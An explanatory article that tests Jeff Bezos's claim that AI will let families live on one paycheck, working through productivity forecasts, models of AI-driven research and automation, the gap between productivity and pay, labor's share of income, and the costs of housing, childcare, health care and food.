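In *AI macroeconomic impact modelling*, Oxford Economics expects generative AI to make the American economy about 3.5% more productive over a decade, with gains slowed by many firms' need to redesign how they work. For the euro area, the European Central Bank's Boris Vujčić said AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth with broad adoption and about half that with slower adoption, according to EconoTimes' *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth* (2026).

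An older forecast is closer to the growth Bezos's prediction requires. Tom Cunningham's compendium *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes a 2023 estimate by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. They assumed that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive and that such work is 60% of the economy, which gives an 18% gain over ten years. They also assumed that AI would speed up innovation enough to add a percentage point to growth. Output would then nearly double in 20 years, which is roughly what a couple with equal pay would need to live on one paycheck.

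If productivity would otherwise grow 1.5% a year, AI has to add 2.6 percentage points a year to produce a 50% raise within a decade, and 5.7 points to double pay. The 2023 estimate of about 2.7 points a year over the first decade just reaches the 2.6 needed for a 50% raise, and the Anthropic Institute's substantial and extreme scenarios pass that level by 2030. The other estimates fall well short. The lowest ones are probably out of date, since Acemoglu chose his inputs before AI agents that write software on their own were generally available. But even larger savings on each task can add little to output if companies use AI for only a small part of the work.

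### Faster coding, fewer extra releases

Software is the best place to look for this problem, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves a record at every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal data to see when each began using AI tools. They compared each developer with a similarly active one in the same week of the previous year, because many people who now appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

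The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. The table shows their combined effect on a developer's output. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review and merge changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Stage of work | Output with AI tools (without = 1) |
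|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity, measured in commits, came with a 30% rise in releases. The researchers also counted new apps in four online marketplaces. The number rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four.

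Demirer and colleagues explain the drop-off by "weak links". People still have to decide what to build, check the code and get the product ready, and more code can't replace that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a very poor substitute for the other. If code and human effort matter equally at some stage, and people put in the same effort as before, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3). Multiplying the code by 2.8 then raises output by 24%, while an unlimited supply of code raises it by 26%.

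That example is harsher than real life, because programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that companies should use smaller teams and move resources to the later stages. AI may also get better at those stages. The study doesn't estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, since they couldn't release software directly, and it leaves out programs that companies write for their own use. Its design is good for a study without random assignment, because both groups had similar trends before adoption and it included placebo tests on coding tools that don't use AI. But it covers only one industry, where AI has advanced furthest, and other kinds of work could have tighter or looser bottlenecks.

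### If AI speeds up research

All of this could change if AI gets good enough to do most of the research that improves AI. Better AI would then find better methods, which would produce still better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that efficiency gains alone, at today's pace, could let the same chips run a hundred times as many AI researchers.

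Such a loop speeds up if better AI makes research more productive faster than researchers use up the easy ideas, and slows down if it doesn't. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate the threshold in terms of algorithmic efficiency, which they define by how little computing it takes to train a model of a given quality. Progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips if a 1% improvement in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. Below that threshold, progress slows down unless companies keep adding both.

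By their rough calculation, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and it has been rising, so AI is below the threshold in September 2026 but could cross it soon. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also warn that AI might become extremely good at improving AI without getting much better at the broad range of things people pay for, and a family's living costs depend on that broad range.

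In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add a second feedback loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. When they fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors in a simple simulation, growth accelerates without limit and reaches what they call a singularity within six years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes another model in which growth may pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks.

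Korinek helped write both the singularity paper and the Anthropic Institute scenarios. In the scenarios, faster research adds less than 1% to labor productivity by 2030. Research in them still depends on physical work that AI can't yet do, and they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. The scenarios paper describes the estimate as probably a lower bound. Results depend heavily on which feedback loops a model includes, so the two papers don't really contradict each other. There isn't yet enough data to settle which loops to include.

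The most useful objection comes from Moll and Imas (2026), two economists who accept the technologists' view of AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they think the explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth that fast would require companies to automate work quickly across the whole economy, not just in software. Customers would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest to produce it. AI would also have to speed up research enormously, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little damage.

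People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, which is hard when automation makes those things cheaper. If AI makes tax returns almost free, families will spend almost nothing on them, and further price cuts will add little to growth. Families will then spend more of their money on things that still need people or scarce materials.

Moll and Imas are arguing against people like Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year. If output per hour and pay both grew 10% a year, a couple could make up for losing a third of their income in a little over four years, and half of it in about seven. That would be more than enough productivity growth for Bezos's prediction, although Amodei expects many people to lose their jobs along the way.

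Moll and Imas suggest productivity growth of 4% to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that it isn't a forecast. If productivity and pay both grew that fast, couples who rely on a second earner for a third of their income could replace that income in 8 to 10 years, and couples with equal pay in 14 to 18. That growth rate is about twice the American average since 1947.

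## Whether productivity gains reach workers' pay

Families can live on one paycheck only if the gains from AI reach them. Bezos told Faber in June that the gains "can't help but be shared". He mentioned the plow, penicillin and the iPhone, which "doesn't get reserved for just a few people", according to the CNBC transcript.

In most of Bezos's examples, people gain as buyers because an invention gives them something better or cheaper. Penicillin, for instance, helps anyone with an infection it can treat, whether or not they have ever worked for a drug company. That example doesn't show whether inventions also raise workers' pay.

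The difference between lower prices and higher pay matters most for rent, because cheaper phones and medicines don't make apartments less scarce. Suppose rent takes a third of a family's spending and the price of everything else halves. The family's living costs fall by a third, which is worth a 50% raise. If its pay doubled instead, it could spend the extra money on anything, including rent, though landlords might charge more if everybody's pay doubled.

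Bezos was more cautious in May about whether gains would be shared. He called American business an engine and told Sorkin, "You want to make sure everybody is sharing in that engine." When Sorkin asked whether people who work at a burger chain should earn more, Bezos said that anyone who wants a different minimum wage should change it, and mentioned that Amazon's entry-level pay in Queens is $23 an hour. He was treating pay as partly a matter of policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gains spread whatever anybody does.

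### How AI can raise output and lower pay

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the standard way to think about whether productivity gains reach workers' pay. It treats production as a list of tasks. Making a shirt, for instance, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. People do some of these tasks, and machines or software do the rest.

When a machine takes over a task, companies need fewer people for it, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But the machine also saves money, so companies can produce more and need more people for the tasks it can't do. This is the productivity effect. Technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, such as the database design and computer security work that came with computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect because it brings labor back into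 production.

Total pay equals output multiplied by the labor share. Automation always lowers the labor share by displacing workers from tasks, while technology that creates new tasks for workers always raises it. Both raise output, so pay rises after automation only if output grows enough to offset the smaller labor share.

Suppose making a basket in the toy economy takes ten equally important tasks, and people do six of them. In the simplest version of the model, the labor share equals people's share of the tasks, so it is 60%, as before. AI then takes over one of the six. Everybody still works 40 hours a week, and a basket still costs $50.

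| | Baskets made in a week | Labor share | Total weekly pay | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 60% | $12,000 | $30.00 |
| AI takes one task and saves a little | 440 | 50% | $11,000 | $27.50 |
| AI takes one task and saves a lot | 600 | 50% | $15,000 | $37.50 |
| AI saves a little, and people get a new task in place of one that machines did | 440 | 60% | $13,200 | $33.00 |

If workers' share of output falls from 60% to 50%, output must rise 20% for hourly pay to stay the same, since 60% divided by 50% is 1.2. With a small saving, output rises only 10% and hourly pay falls 8%, while a large saving raises output 50% and pay 25%.

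If pay rises more slowly than productivity, a couple has to wait longer to live on one paycheck. Two equal earners need the remaining paycheck to double to keep the same income. If AI takes over one task in this example and nothing replaces it, output per hour has to rise by 140% for pay to double. At 2.1% growth a year, that takes 42 years, compared with 33 if pay kept pace with productivity.

Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that "so-so technologies" threaten workers more than brilliant ones do. So-so technologies are just good enough to replace people but save little money, so the productivity effect is small. They give the example of automated customer service, which replaced human agents and is generally thought to be worse. Automation saves more money where labor is scarce and expensive, which they think may explain why workers seem to have fared better with it in Germany, Japan and South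 Korea than in the United States.

If Bezos is right about a labor shortage, automation would be more likely to raise pay once the shortage began. But he expects the shortage to come from people quitting because they can already afford to, so the shortage can't explain how they could afford to quit in the first place.

### What happened after farm machinery

Bezos often mentions the plow, and Acemoglu and Restrepo use later farm machinery as one of their main examples. American farms adopted horse-powered reapers and harvesters in the mid-nineteenth century, and the labor share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Farming was then about a third of the economy. Total demand for labor still grew because production moved into industry, where more of the income went to workers. The labor share within industry also rose, from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890, as factories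 and offices created new kinds of jobs.

So workers as a whole did gain, as Bezos says, but much of the gain depended on new work outside farming. To see whether that pattern has continued, Acemoglu and Restrepo split the growth of total pay per person since the Second World War into its causes:

| Contribution to growth in total pay per person, % a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.54 |
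| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Total growth, including smaller effects | 2.5 | 1.33 |

In the forty years before 1987, new tasks for workers almost exactly offset those lost to automation, and total pay grew about as fast as output. Over the next thirty years, automation displaced workers faster, new tasks appeared more slowly, and productivity growth weakened. The change in the mix of tasks alone reduced demand for labor by about 10% over that period.

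These estimates are indirect because Acemoglu and Restrepo didn't observe who did which task. They looked for changes in each industry's labor share that the prices of labor and capital couldn't explain, and assumed that markets were competitive. If weaker unions gave employers more bargaining power, this method would count some of the effect as displacement. Their estimates agree with separate measures of automation across industries, so bargaining power is unlikely to explain all of the estimated displacement. They also estimated the effect of industrial robots directly and, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 0.42% and the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points.

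The supply of new tasks is the hardest part to forecast for AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the labor share dips as AI spreads, then settles near 40% if no new tasks appear and near 60% if new tasks keep pace with automation. If the share fell from 60% to 40%, output would have to rise by half just to keep total pay the same.

### If AI can do nearly every task

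New tasks don't help workers if AI can do them too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks all human tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and models AI as taking on the least demanding tasks first. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for AI that can do all these tasks.

In their model, pay depends on a race between automation and investment. Automation pushes people into the tasks that remain, where they compete with one another. Investment in machines and computers raises the value of those tasks, because production needs every kind of task and the human ones become the bottleneck. If automation gets too far ahead, there are more people than the remaining tasks require. Some then have to do work that machines also do, and everyone's wage falls to what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

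| Scenario | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| AI can do everything within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before AI can do everything |
| AI can do everything within 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, after which many hard tasks remain | Growth later slows as automation does | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

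With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages collapse to about 36% of their starting level. The two AGI scenarios have far more productivity growth than Bezos's prediction requires, but a couple with equal starting pay who depended on wages would be worse off with two paychecks after the collapse than with one before it. Wages can also fall while many tasks still require people, as in the last scenario, where they take eight or nine years to recover.

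Bezos told Sorkin that "we humans are never going to run out of problems", and that the real job of a software engineer is to identify problems and help solve them. In Korinek and Suh's terms, he is assuming that the list of human tasks has no end. They agree that wages could rise forever in that case, but only if enough hard tasks remain and automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. New problems would also create paid work for people only if people remained better than AI at some part of solving them.

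In one extension of the model, AI also speeds up research, which raises the returns to every input, including labor. In another, production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and wages do worse. If that input accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the mildest scenario.

Restrepo's newer paper on AGI, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), reaches a less drastic result. In it, people may keep some of the work that growth doesn't depend on, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Labor's share of the economy approaches zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing. A tiny share of an enormous economy could still provide good salaries, so a labor share near zero doesn't by itself mean that workers are poor.

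In Korinek and Suh's model, the typical household also owns capital, so it gains from the investment boom even as its wage collapses. Most real households own much less capital than they would need to benefit this way, so proposals to share the gains usually involve taxes or wider ownership of capital.

### The gap between productivity and pay since 1979

The best-known evidence that productivity gains don't automatically raise workers' pay is a chart in *The Productivity–Pay Gap*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. It compares output per hour with the hourly pay of production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80% of the private-sector workforce.

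| Growth after inflation | Productivity | Typical workers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1948 to late 1979 | 117% | 91% |
| Late 1979 to early 2026 | 93% | 34% |
| Late 2019 to early 2026 | 12% | 6% |

Typical pay has grown about 0.6% a year since 1979, compared with 1.4% for productivity. At 0.6% a year, a couple who needed a 50% raise would wait more than 60 years for it. The institute blames the gap on governments tolerating high unemployment to keep inflation down, raising the minimum wage less often, failing to protect unions, cutting taxes on top incomes and deregulating industries such as trucking. It says pay and productivity climbed together until the late 1970s, although in its own figures pay was already some way behind by then.

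One objection to charts like this is that they leave out benefits such as health insurance, which have become a larger part of pay. The institute's chart includes benefits. It also subtracts depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, because that part of output isn't income for anyone.

If prices rise faster for the things workers buy than for the things their employers sell, workers' buying power will lag behind productivity even when the labor share stays the same. The institute adjusts both lines for inflation and maintains that the entire gap reflects inequality. Winship and Horpedahl think the Consumer Price Index overstates inflation. If the institute used that index for both lines, both would be too low, but the overstatement wouldn't create a gap between them.

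The chart also compares everyone's output with the pay of non-managers only. Some of the money that didn't reach them went to better-paid employees, and the rest went to profits. The share that went to highly paid husbands seems to have had the effect Bezos expects, since their wives were the ones who cut back on paid work in the 1990s.

Stansbury and Summers (2017), in *Productivity and Pay*, asked whether pay grows faster when productivity does, even if pay lags behind productivity over the decades. Both can be true if, for example, something steadily holds pay growth one percentage point below productivity growth. The gap then keeps widening, but an extra point of productivity growth still brings an extra point of pay growth.

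Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers compared changes in pay and productivity over periods of one to five years, controlling for unemployment. Between 1973 and 2016, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with roughly 0.7 to 1 extra point of growth in median and average pay. The link was also substantial for production and nonsupervisory workers, according to their summary for VoxEU. They think slow productivity growth was part of the problem for workers. Productivity growth averaged 2.7% a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.3% from 1973 to 2016, according to American Experiment's *Productivity and pay are linked*.

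These estimates are the best evidence for Bezos on pay. They imply that if AI added two points a year to productivity growth, typical pay growth would rise from 0.6% to between 2% and 2.6%, and a 50% raise would take 16 to 20 years. But the estimates are somewhat fragile. The Economic Policy Institute's *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings* replied that small changes in how the calculation handles unemployment substantially weaken some of the results. Unemployment matters because workers can bargain for more when jobs are easy to find, regardless of productivity.

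In a 2018 version of the paper, Stansbury and Summers also tested whether technology caused the gap between productivity and pay. If it did, they reasoned, the gap should widen faster when productivity grows faster. They found little sign of this and concluded that future productivity growth would probably raise pay almost one for one.

That test is less convincing against Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, in which so-so technologies displace workers without raising productivity much. Such technologies could widen the gap in years when productivity grows slowly. The estimates also come from decades when people still did most tasks, so they are a reasonable guide if AI works like earlier technology but a poor one if it can do most jobs.

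### Labor's share of income in 2026

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) also reported the drop.

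The Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower measure of labor's share covers nonfarm businesses and leaves out government, nonprofits and the value of living in a home one owns. It was 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In early 2000 it was 63.9%, according to Popular Information. If the share had stayed at that level and output had grown just as much, pay would now be about 21% higher. A raise of that size for one earner would replace the income of a second who brings in a sixth of the family's total.

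Pay can rise even as workers' share falls. By the bureau's first estimate, real hourly pay rose 1.0% in the year to the third quarter, about half the 2.1% rise in productivity.

The labor share began falling long before companies started using AI chatbots. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the usual explanations. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the split between pay and profits mostly came before the AI boom. He wrote that "productivity growth protects margins, not income," and noted that a rise in oil prices had wiped out much of the year's pay growth.

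Some economists attribute more of the drop in labor's share of income since the pandemic to AI. One at Navy Federal, a credit union, told S&P Global (2026) that companies are putting so much money into AI and data storage that income is shifting toward capital, with the returns going largely to shareholders. This could happen even if AI has not yet raised productivity at the companies that use it, because firms that sell chips and computing already earn large profits from the boom. Gross domestic income also counts depreciation, the money companies set aside to replace equipment, which makes neither workers nor shareholders richer. AI chips need replacing quickly, so depreciation may explain part of the drop in labor's share.

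Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, argues that the money workers are missing hasn't all gone to shareholders. Her figures cover the 11 years to the first quarter of 2026 and aren't adjusted for inflation:

| Type of income | Growth |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Rental income, including what homeowners save by not renting | 92% |
| Taxes on production and imports, including tariffs | 87% |
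| Corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |
| Dividends and interest paid out | 52% |

Long is right that labor's loss isn't automatically a gain for shareholders. But growth rates don't show how many dollars went to each type of income, and profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders, who usually benefit through a higher share price. Rental income is the most relevant item for Bezos's prediction because couples who rent are paying it, while those who own their home may be receiving some of it only on paper. Long sees it as a sign that the country builds too little housing.

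AI probably accounts for a small part of the long decline in labor's share and a larger part of the change since about 2023, mainly through investment and profits. This history is weak evidence of how AI will affect labor's share once most companies use it heavily. But it undercuts the claim that productivity gains inevitably reach workers, since for 25 years a growing part of those gains has gone elsewhere.

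### Amazon's job cuts

Bezos has denied that AI caused Amazon's 30,000 corporate job cuts, though alongside the company's $200 billion of planned capital spending they look like a textbook case of capital replacing labor. Fore put the two figures side by side in an article about Bezos's prediction. When Sorkin brought up the layoffs in May, Bezos interrupted to say "Not because of AI", according to CNBC. Sorkin mentioned that Jack Dorsey, another technology executive, attributes his own company's layoffs directly to AI, and Bezos said Amazon wasn't seeing the same kind of thing.

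Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI is behind a company's job cuts, because a company that hired too many people in the pandemic and one whose software now does more of the work will both end up with fewer employees. Executives also have reasons to prefer one explanation to another. Crediting AI can impress investors, while Bezos has a reason to play down its role because he is trying to persuade the public not to fear it.

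The job cuts can't be paying for much of the investment. If each job cost Amazon $250,000 a year, which is only a guess, cutting 30,000 would save $7.5 billion a year, less than 4% of the planned capital spending. Those jobs are also only about 2% of Amazon's workforce, which the Miami Herald's *Jeff Bezos makes strong argument about impact of AI on jobs* puts at more than 1.5 million.

Even if AI caused all the cuts, Bezos could still be right about the whole economy. The Miami Herald article points out that one company can lose jobs during a national labor shortage if the people who leave take new jobs that the same productivity gains create. American farms shed workers for a century while factories and offices hired them. Amazon's $200 billion also pays for the work of construction crews, electricians and chip factory workers, most of whom aren't on its payroll. If Amazon's prices fall,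 customers have more to spend at other businesses, which may then hire.

A company that adopts AI early may hire more people because it is winning customers from slower rivals, which then lay people off. Its hiring alone therefore doesn't show that AI creates jobs overall. To measure the overall effect, one has to add up pay and employment across all companies, including those that shrink or close.

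The pay of the new jobs also matters. Suppose a manager loses a $150,000 job at Amazon and finds another for $90,000. The manager still has work, and employers could even be short of staff. But unless prices have fallen a lot, the family needs its second paycheck more than before.

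## Whether AI would make housing, childcare and other family costs cheaper

Falling prices could let a family live on one paycheck even if nobody got a raise. But prices would have to fall for the things that take up most of the family's budget, and in May Bezos named only food and housing construction. The table shows spending on these and other items. The figures for couples come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2023* (2024), and those for all households from the bureau's *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026).

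| Share of spending | Married couples with children under 18, 2023 | All households, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 30.6% | 33.9% |
| Transportation | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| Insurance and pensions | 15.1% | 12.4% |
| Food | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Health care | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| Entertainment | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Everything else | 11.6% | 11.2% |

Housing and health care make up 44% of what couples with children spend, excluding insurance and pensions. Those are mostly Social Security contributions and retirement saving, which shrink when somebody stops earning. If a couple spends everything it earns and the prices of housing and health care don't change, everything else would have to get 60% cheaper before the couple could give up a third of its income, and 90% cheaper before it could give up half. Free food would cut the budget by only 16%.

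The survey counts day care as part of housing, so it does not list childcare separately. In 2015, housing made up 36.3% of spending for couples whose oldest child was under 6 and 27.5% for couples whose oldest was 18 or over, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Married couples with oldest child under age 6 spent 36.3 percent* (2017). Day care may be one reason for the difference.

Childcare also has little weight in the Consumer Price Index, the main measure of American inflation, because the index averages over all households, including those without children. Day care and preschool make up just under 0.7% of it, about as much as water and sewer services (Fortune, 2026). A couple that takes home $90,000 and pays $12,000 for childcare spends 13% of its take-home pay on it. If childcare became 50% more expensive, the index would rise by about a third of 1%, but the extra cost would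 take nearly 7% of the couple's take-home pay.

### Prices since 2000

Official price data show which of these items got cheaper during the last wave of new technology. Global Markets Investor's *The rise in the prices of necessities this century has been massive* lists price changes from January 2000 to June 2025. Human Progress' *Rethinking the Cost of Living with Mark Perry’s “Chart of the Century”* gives the overall rise in consumer prices to December 2025 and the rise in average hourly pay, which was 131%. Dividing the growth in an item's price by the growth in pay shows how much longer or shorter a typical worker has to work to buy it.

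| | Rise in price | Change in hours of work needed to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital services | 271% | +61% |
| College tuition and fees | 194% | +27% |
| Childcare and nursery school | 152% | +9% |
| Medical care services | 144% | +6% |
| Housing | 108% | −10% |
| Food and beverages | 103% | −12% |
| All consumer prices | 93% | −17% |

The pay figures cover six more months than most of the price figures, so the first six items look a percent or two cheaper than they should. The childcare figure is the least certain. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* (2026) puts the rise at 185% by September 2025, which would mean paying for childcare takes 23% more work instead of 9%. Both figures can't be right, because childcare prices didn't rise 13% in three months.

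Prices of manufactured goods rose much less or fell. Televisions have become 98% cheaper since 1997, according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed*, although much of that drop comes from statisticians adjusting prices for better screens. Toys, software and cell phone service also became cheaper. Prices of clothing, furniture and new cars rose, but less than pay.

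Human Progress says prices rose faster than pay where governments intervene most, through subsidies and regulation. This fits hospitals and tuition. But governments also regulate housing heavily, and by this measure housing rose a little less than pay. The national housing figure averages over big differences between cities. It tracks rents, including an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, but leaves out the price of buying a house, which worries many young couples.

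The prices of groceries and housing, the two things Bezos expects to get cheaper, have lately risen faster than most. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Cumulative percent change in Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCE) price index*, consumer prices rose 18.6% from January 2020 to May 2025. Grocery prices rose 24.4% and housing and utilities 26.4%, while goods as a whole rose 9.4%.

### Cost disease

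Government is involved in hospitals, colleges and day care centers, but these services also need many workers for each customer, and that number is hard to reduce. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why such services keep getting more expensive compared with other things. Their example was the string quartet, which needs as many players today as in Beethoven's time, though the players now expect a modern wage. Economists call this rise in the relative price of services whose productivity grows slowly *cost disease*.

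Suppose the toy economy also has a day care center, and leave out the owners' share to keep the numbers simple. A factory worker makes one basket an hour, and a carer looks after four children at a time. Both earn $30 an hour, so a basket costs $30 and an hour of care for one child costs $7.50. AI then doubles the factory worker's output, but a carer can still look after only four children. Pay in the two jobs has to stay equal, because otherwise carers would leave to make baskets.

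| | Before AI | Basket prices fall | Pay rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay in both jobs | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Price of a basket | $30 | $15 | $30 |
| Price of an hour of childcare | $7.50 | $7.50 | $15 |
| Hours of childcare that cost as much as one basket | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Hours of childcare that an hour's pay buys | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Childcare becomes twice as expensive compared with baskets, whether basket prices fall or pay rises. Yet nobody is worse off, because an hour's pay buys as much childcare as before and twice as many baskets. The "disease" is only that childcare doesn't get easier to afford while everything else does, so it takes up a growing share of the family's bills.

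Restaurants and supermarkets both sell food, but restaurants need far more labor to serve it, and their prices have risen more. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), restaurant and takeout meals in October cost about four times as much as in the early 1980s, and groceries a little over three times as much. Goods other than food and energy cost 1.69 times as much, and services other than energy cost 4.5 times as much.

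Cost disease can't explain everything in the table of prices since 2000. If a service's productivity doesn't grow at all, labor costs alone should raise its price about as fast as pay, which rose 131%. Childcare prices rose somewhat more than that, and hospital prices rose about twice as much. Something else must have been raising hospital prices, such as more elaborate treatment or weak competition between hospitals. College textbook prices also rose faster than pay, even though printing a book takes very little labor. A likelier reason is that professors choose the books and students have to pay for them.

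Childcare is less of an obstacle to Bezos's prediction than it might seem, because a family in which one parent stays home with small children mostly stops paying for it. If childcare prices rise in line with pay, that family saves the same share of a paycheck as it would today. Rent and health insurance are harder to avoid, because a family needs them whether it has one earner or two.

### Where AI could cut the cost of services

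A day care center could use AI for billing, scheduling and the records its inspectors require. If that work makes up 10% of its costs, which is a guess, eliminating that expense would take $1,200 off a $12,000 bill. Most of the remaining cost is staff, and states limit how many children each adult may look after. Many states allow four infants per adult. Raising the limit to five would cut the cost of carers per child by 20% without any AI, but each baby would get less attention. Even if a state let software watch over the children, many parents would still want a person to pick up a crying baby.

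The labor shortage Bezos predicts would make this worse, because day care centers would have to pay more to keep their staff and would raise their fees. Demand would fall as some parents stayed home with their own children, but the supply of care could fall further, because a carer who quits to look after one child may have been looking after four.

Health care has more work that AI could do. Software can already read scans, write up a doctor's notes and process insurance claims. But nurses still have to turn patients over in bed, and the law still requires licensed people to make many of the decisions. The savings would also reach most families indirectly, because two-thirds of what the average household spent on health care in 2025 went to insurance premiums. A hospital's savings on paperwork would help a family only if competition made the hospital charge less and the insurer lower its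 premiums.

Similarly, AI may be able to teach college subjects cheaply, but students also pay for a degree that employers recognize, and a college whose applicants compete for places has little reason to lower its price when its costs fall. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Expenditures*, married couples with children spent an average of $3,213 on education in 2024, about twice the average for all households. These costs are concentrated in a few years, so tuition can keep both parents working long after their children leave day care.

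Food is more promising, but the possible saving is small. The average household spent $6,491 on groceries in 2025, or 8% of its budget, and $4,142 on eating out. Farmers receive about 16 cents of each dollar Americans spend on food, according to the Department of Agriculture, so cheaper farming alone can't lower food bills much. Most of the money goes to processing, transport, shops and kitchens, where robots would have to do a lot of the physical work to cut costs. If AI and robots halved the price of groceries, the average household would save about 4% of its spending.

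Cars may matter more than food, though Bezos didn't mention them. Spending on vehicle insurance rose 12.3% in 2024. Meyers, Paulin and Thiel, who analyze spending for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, attribute this to more severe accident claims and more expensive repairs, due partly to a shortage of mechanics. If self-driving cars crash less, they could reduce the claims, the repair costs and the shortage. A family may also be able to give up its second car if one earner stops working.

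### The parts of a house price

Housing matters most here because it is the largest family cost and the one Bezos addresses in detail. Married couples whose oldest child was between 6 and 17 spent $21,066 on shelter alone in 2024, 25% more than in 2020, according to FRED. The main costs of a new home are land, construction, financing and permission to build.

Bezos expects AI to make home construction cheaper. The National Association of Home Builders, a trade group, found in a 2024 survey of its members that construction made up 64% of the price of a new single-family house and the finished lot 14%. If construction costs fell by 30% and builders passed on the whole saving, the house would cost 19% less. Software can help with design and scheduling, but a 30% cut would probably also require cheaper materials and robots on building sites. For now, AI may be making housing more expensive, because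 data centers compete with it for electricity and electricians.

Cheaper construction would also take a long time to lower housing costs for most families. The United States builds about 1.4 million homes a year, roughly 1% of the number that already exist. An existing home gets cheaper only when builders put up enough new ones nearby to give buyers an alternative.

Land is a small part of a house's price where land is plentiful, and the largest part in the most expensive cities. A family buying a $1.5 million house in San Francisco is mostly paying for the lot. Halving the cost of building wouldn't make that house affordable on one ordinary salary, and buyers with more money left over might bid more for the lot.

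The mortgage rate affects a home buyer's monthly payment as much as the price does. A 30-year mortgage of $400,000 costs $2,528 a month at 6.5% interest and $2,027 at 4.5%, so a two-point drop in the rate lowers the payment about as much as a 20% cut in the price. But AI could easily push rates up. Economists generally expect faster growth to raise interest rates, because people who expect to be richer save less and companies borrow more to invest.

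### Zoning and permits

Bezos said rents are high because governments subsidize demand and restrict supply, which he called "econ 101". He said Airbnb was not to blame, because New York City has all but outlawed short-term rentals and its rents are still very high. The permit software he described would review a building plan in ten seconds. If it rejected the plan, it would list the reasons, and the builder could fix the plan, resubmit it and start work the next day.

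Economists mostly agree with him about supply, and the effect is large in some places. Joseph Gyourko and Jacob Krimmel measured it by comparing what builders pay for land on which they are allowed to build a house with what homeowners pay for a slightly bigger yard. Without restrictions on building, the two should cost about the same per square foot. They found a gap of roughly $400,000 per quarter acre in the San Francisco area and $150,000 to $200,000 around Los Angeles, New York and Seattle. The gap was small in many other cities.

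The home builders' association estimated in 2021 that regulation accounts for 24% of the price of a new single-family house nationwide. Builders have an interest in a high estimate, and theirs includes the cost of building codes that buyers may value, such as rules on wiring and fire safety. Gyourko and Krimmel's estimate is better evidence because it is based on what people paid for land.
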